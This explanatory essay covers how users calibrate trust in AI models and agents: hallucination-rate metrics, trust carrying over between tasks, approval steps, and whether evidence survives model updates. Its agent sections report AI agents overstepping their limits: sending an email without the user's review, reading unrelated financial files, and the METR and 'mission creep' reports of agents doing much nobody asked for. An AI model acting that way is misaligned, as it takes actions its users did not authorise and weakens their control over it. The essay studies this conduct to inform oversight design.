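Even a model's humility is difficult to verify once for all users. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to it with a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer.

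Rates differ widely among the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest, at 8%.

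A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, and a low rate doesn't mean that its answers are reliable. Suppose that two models each face 100 questions and never give partial answers:

| | Model that knows a lot | Model that knows little |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 10 |
| Questions it can't answer correctly | 20 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 55% | 8% |
| Wrong answers | 11 | about 7 |
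| Share of its answers that are wrong | 12% | 42% |

A user who acts on every answer she gets should prefer the model that can answer many questions correctly, even though its rate is much higher. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, seems to roughly match the left-hand column. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, would then be about 57% (12 out of 21).

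Which figure matters depends on the user. The tenant can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so she needs to know what share of the answers she receives will be wrong. A doctor with a reference book beside her may care more about whether the model will indicate when she needs to look something up. The test measures recall, so neither figure shows how well a chatbot can answer questions about a lease that someone has pasted in. One number doesn't hold for every use, and Artificial Analysis also breaks its results down by field and, for software, by programming language.

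### Trust that carries over from one task to another

People who use one AI system for many tasks tend to form a single opinion of it. Heersmink and his co-authors suggest that chatbots encourage this by seeming human. A chatbot calls itself "I", and a pause before an answer can feel like thought. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites more direct evidence from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

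In that experiment, 240 American adults worked with what looked like a single AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in an order that varied between people. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

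People carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A person who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's began the next about 3 points higher. (A simpler analysis, which adjusts less for some people being more optimistic in general, gives about 4.) So if one person finishes the picture questions thinking the AI is right 90% of the time and another finishes the grammar task thinking 40%, their first guesses about its travel plans will differ by about 15 points for this reason alone.

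People also learned slowly within a task, changing their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, required. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being right, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen it give two right answers and two wrong ones. After one more right answer, Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 60%, but if she updated as the participants did, she would raise it only to about 55%. A bad first impression from another task therefore fades slowly.

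Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone who knows only that a system is good at one task has some reason to expect it to be good at another, because abilities often go together in people and in language models. Carrying over three points in ten might be sensible where the abilities are related, but it is a mistake where they aren't, and the participants couldn't tell which case they were in. The researchers suggest that designers show how reliable a system is at each kind of task.

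Older experiments found that people distinguish to some extent between tasks when deciding how much to trust a system. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people watched a robot succeed or fail at a task and then rated their trust in it for other tasks. Their trust changed most for tasks in the same category, but also changed a little for tasks in a different one. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) used an AI that answered trivia and mathematics questions and was confidently wrong about only one of the two subjects. People's trust in its answers on the two subjects diverged. The paper also reports that five answers with misleading confidence were enough to affect users' trust for a long time.

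Users' existing trust in automation and knowledge of AI also matter. In the 2026 experiment, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation expected the AI to be about 8 points more accurate before they had seen any results. A 28-point difference on the previous task would have the same effect. People who knew more about AI were also more optimistic, so general education about AI may not make users more cautious.

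A year of excellent recipes from a chatbot gives a tenant hardly any evidence about how reliable it is on tenancy law, though she will probably feel that she has some.

### Whether the agent should have acted at all

A user can read a chatbot's advice and decide to ignore it, but an AI agent with access to her email and files can act before she has seen anything. Her trust domain then includes whether the agent avoids actions she didn't ask for, as well as whether it does its task correctly.

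Pochampally and colleagues studied this with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study, which can run commands, edit files and send messages. Each student had it do five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task the students rated it from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The table gives the average for three of them:

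| Task | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

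Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. Their ratings did not differ significantly between tasks on how much supervision the agent needed, how well they could foresee its actions, or how much they wanted to verify the result.

Students were about as relaxed about the assignment as about the schedule, even though the researchers had classed the assignment as the highest-stakes task and had expected high stakes to matter. Students could look at the file before handing it in, whereas the email had already gone to someone else and they couldn't get it back. The researchers conclude that irreversibility and visibility to others probably make people withdraw trust, and that high stakes alone don't.

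All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Many thought the email itself was fine. One called it risky not to check the message first but said the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user is sorry the agent acted without her authorisation, even though it acted competently. They distinguish it from the disappointment that follows a wrong answer, and from the confusion of airline pilots who can't tell what their autopilot is doing.

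Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, and several disliked that it read unrelated financial documents while searching for the tuition deadline. By the end, 14 students rated the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier, but none ruled out using it. The most common request, from 15 students, was for better previews of what the agent was about to do.

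"Without authorisation" is an odd description of an email that the task told students to have the agent send. One student raised this point, saying they had told the agent to send the message but still expected it to stop so that someone could review the text. Perhaps the students had authorised the agent to send an email but had not approved the text it sent.

The study has limits, most of them noted in the paper. The students all came from one department and did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without a preview, so the main result is partly a reaction to that design. The email task had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may be due to worse emails. Worse emails are a weaker explanation for the students' wish to be asked first, which was rated near the top of the scale.

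The same students trusted the agent differently from task to task, which seems to conflict with the evidence that trust carries over. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over their view of a system's competence but decide separately how much freedom to give it for each kind of action. This explanation fits both sets of results, though their study didn't test it directly.

#### Approval steps and limits on access

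A preview takes the wording of the email out of the user's trust domain, because she now checks it each time. But she now has to trust the agent to show her every message before it goes out. If the model decides when to ask her, testers have to establish that it always asks. If the email program refuses to send anything until she clicks a button, an engineer can verify that by inspecting ordinary code, regardless of how the model reaches its decisions. An agent with no access to the email account is safer still, but less useful.

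Someone who has approved fifty requests to read files in a morning will probably approve the next one without looking. Pochampally and colleagues propose that users set rules for each type of action, such as having the system always ask before sending and never ask before searching. They warn that if the settings are too complicated, people may allow everything.

Without such limits, it is harder to verify that an agent respected the user's restrictions than that it completed a task. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an agent's goals into transient ones, which it completes and can then forget, and invariant ones, which it must always respect. Writing to the professor is a transient goal, while sending nothing that the student hasn't seen is an invariant one that applies during every other task too, even when breaking it would be faster. A test that scores only whether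 tasks were finished could give full marks to an agent that broke the invariant goal every time.

Sifakis also argues that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, not only on its behaviour. Suppose an agent has never emailed a professor without approval. It may be following the student's rule, or it may never have found a professor's address. Testers could distinguish these cases by giving the agent an address. This suggests that more varied behavioural tests can provide some of what Sifakis wants from an account of the agent's reasoning, although testers can only try the situations they think of.

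Agents sometimes go far beyond their instructions. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had done much that nobody had asked for. Ordinary users meet the problem in smaller ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is one commentator's judgement, based on use and other people's reports, not a measurement.

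### When evidence survives an update

When GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September, independent tests found that it hallucinated significantly less, according to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November and scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but a Chinese review, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), reported that the hallucination rate had gone up. Artificial Analysis' page on the older model, *GPT-6 Astra*, now marks it as deprecated and suggests the newer one. On this evidence, a user who chose GPT-6 Astra in September because it made up fewer facts, and then moved to its successor, would have a model that scores higher overall but makes up facts more often.

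Knowing when a new version counts as the same system would help a user tell whether old evidence still applies. Under the criterion in "How the purposes of use set the domain", it is the same system if it has the same function, commitments and level of trustworthiness, even if its parts differ. Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives the example of two parcel-sorting machines that can be the same system even though they use different models. But two copies of one fracture detector can become different systems if one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other doesn't.

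The hospital case is a useful warning to a patient who has read about good results at the other hospital. But the criterion generally gives a user little help, because levels of trustworthiness can be coarse. In a simple example from the paper, accuracy is the only commitment, and the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. If an update cuts accuracy from 99% to 91%, the system still counts as the same one, although it now makes nine times as many mistakes. If the next update cuts accuracy to 89%, it counts as a different system.

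Using the criterion as evidence is also circular. To establish that the new version is the same system, someone has to find out that it is as trustworthy as the old one, which is what the user wanted to learn. The account may be a good theory of what AI systems are, and it could help a regulator decide when a product needs a new licence, but someone still has to test the new version.

#### Four grades of copy

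In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) compare the outputs of a system and its copy. They count a system as a copy of another if it has the same learning algorithm and different training data, or the same data and a different algorithm. Both systems receive the same description of a case and give a probability for each possible result. Ceragioli and Primiero define four grades of trustworthy copy, and three of them depend on which results are relevant to the user.

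One of their examples is software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is, for a user who only cares about moderate, major and extreme cases. With some invented probabilities, the grades look like this:

| | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Justifiably trustworthy: every probability is the same | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
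| Equally trustworthy: the relevant ones are the same | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Weakly trustworthy: the relevant ones are the same or higher | 45% | 15% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Almost trustworthy: as above, but the set of possible results may change | 50% | 0% | 25% | 17% | 8% |

This is nearly a test of whether a user can still trust a system after an update, because the relevant results are those the user's purpose depends on. The copy in the third row is as good as the original for a doctor deciding whom to treat urgently, but not for a researcher counting minor cases. An update can therefore invalidate one user's evidence for trusting the system without invalidating another's.

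Ceragioli and Primiero also prove how the grades combine along a chain of copies. If version 2 preserves the moderate, major and extreme results of version 1, and version 3 preserves only the major and extreme results of version 2, then version 3 is guaranteed to preserve only the major and extreme results of version 1. After many updates, a user may be able to rely on very little of her original test.

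Weak trustworthiness needs particular care over a long chain of copies because it allows the relevant probabilities to rise at each step, on the principle that it is better to overestimate a serious illness than to miss it. Suppose that the estimated chance of at least moderate hepatitis rises from 30% to 40%, then to 55% and then to 75% for the same patient. Each version is a weakly trustworthy copy of the one before, and the last is a weakly trustworthy copy of the first, but by then the clinic is sending nearly everyone for further tests. A user who can't tolerate many false alarms has to count "absent" as a relevant result too.

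The definitions apply to one case at a time and require exact probabilities, so testing cannot confirm that a system meets them for a whole population. They fit a chatbot less well than a diagnostic program, because nobody can list everything a chatbot might write. A tester could sort a chatbot's answers into right, wrong and declined, and then check whether an update had made wrong answers more likely, which is the comparison that matters to the September buyer of Astra.

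#### Comparing the old version with the new

A user who tested the old version doesn't always have to start again. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong too or where the two disagree. So

error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + rate of disagreement

For example, the bookkeeper's original test of the invoice system was just large enough to show that it misread no more than 0.8% of amounts. After an update, she could run both versions on 3,000 recent invoices and have a spreadsheet compare the results. If they never disagree, the rate of disagreement is probably below 0.1%, by the calculation for error-free tests, and the new version's error rate is probably below about 0.9%. (The 0.8% and 0.1% limits each hold with 95% confidence, so she can be at least 90% confident that both hold.) She doesn't need to know the correct amount on any of the 3,000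 invoices to make this comparison, and if the versions disagree about 12 of them, she only has to look at those 12.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes more work. Two answers can use entirely different words and still give the tenant the same advice, so somebody has to judge whether they agree, and the same version may answer differently on different days. An agent's actions are easier to compare in one respect, since a log will show whether the new version sent an email that the old one would have left as a draft. Every comparison requires the old version to be still running, so the bookkeeper should make hers before the maker switches that version off.
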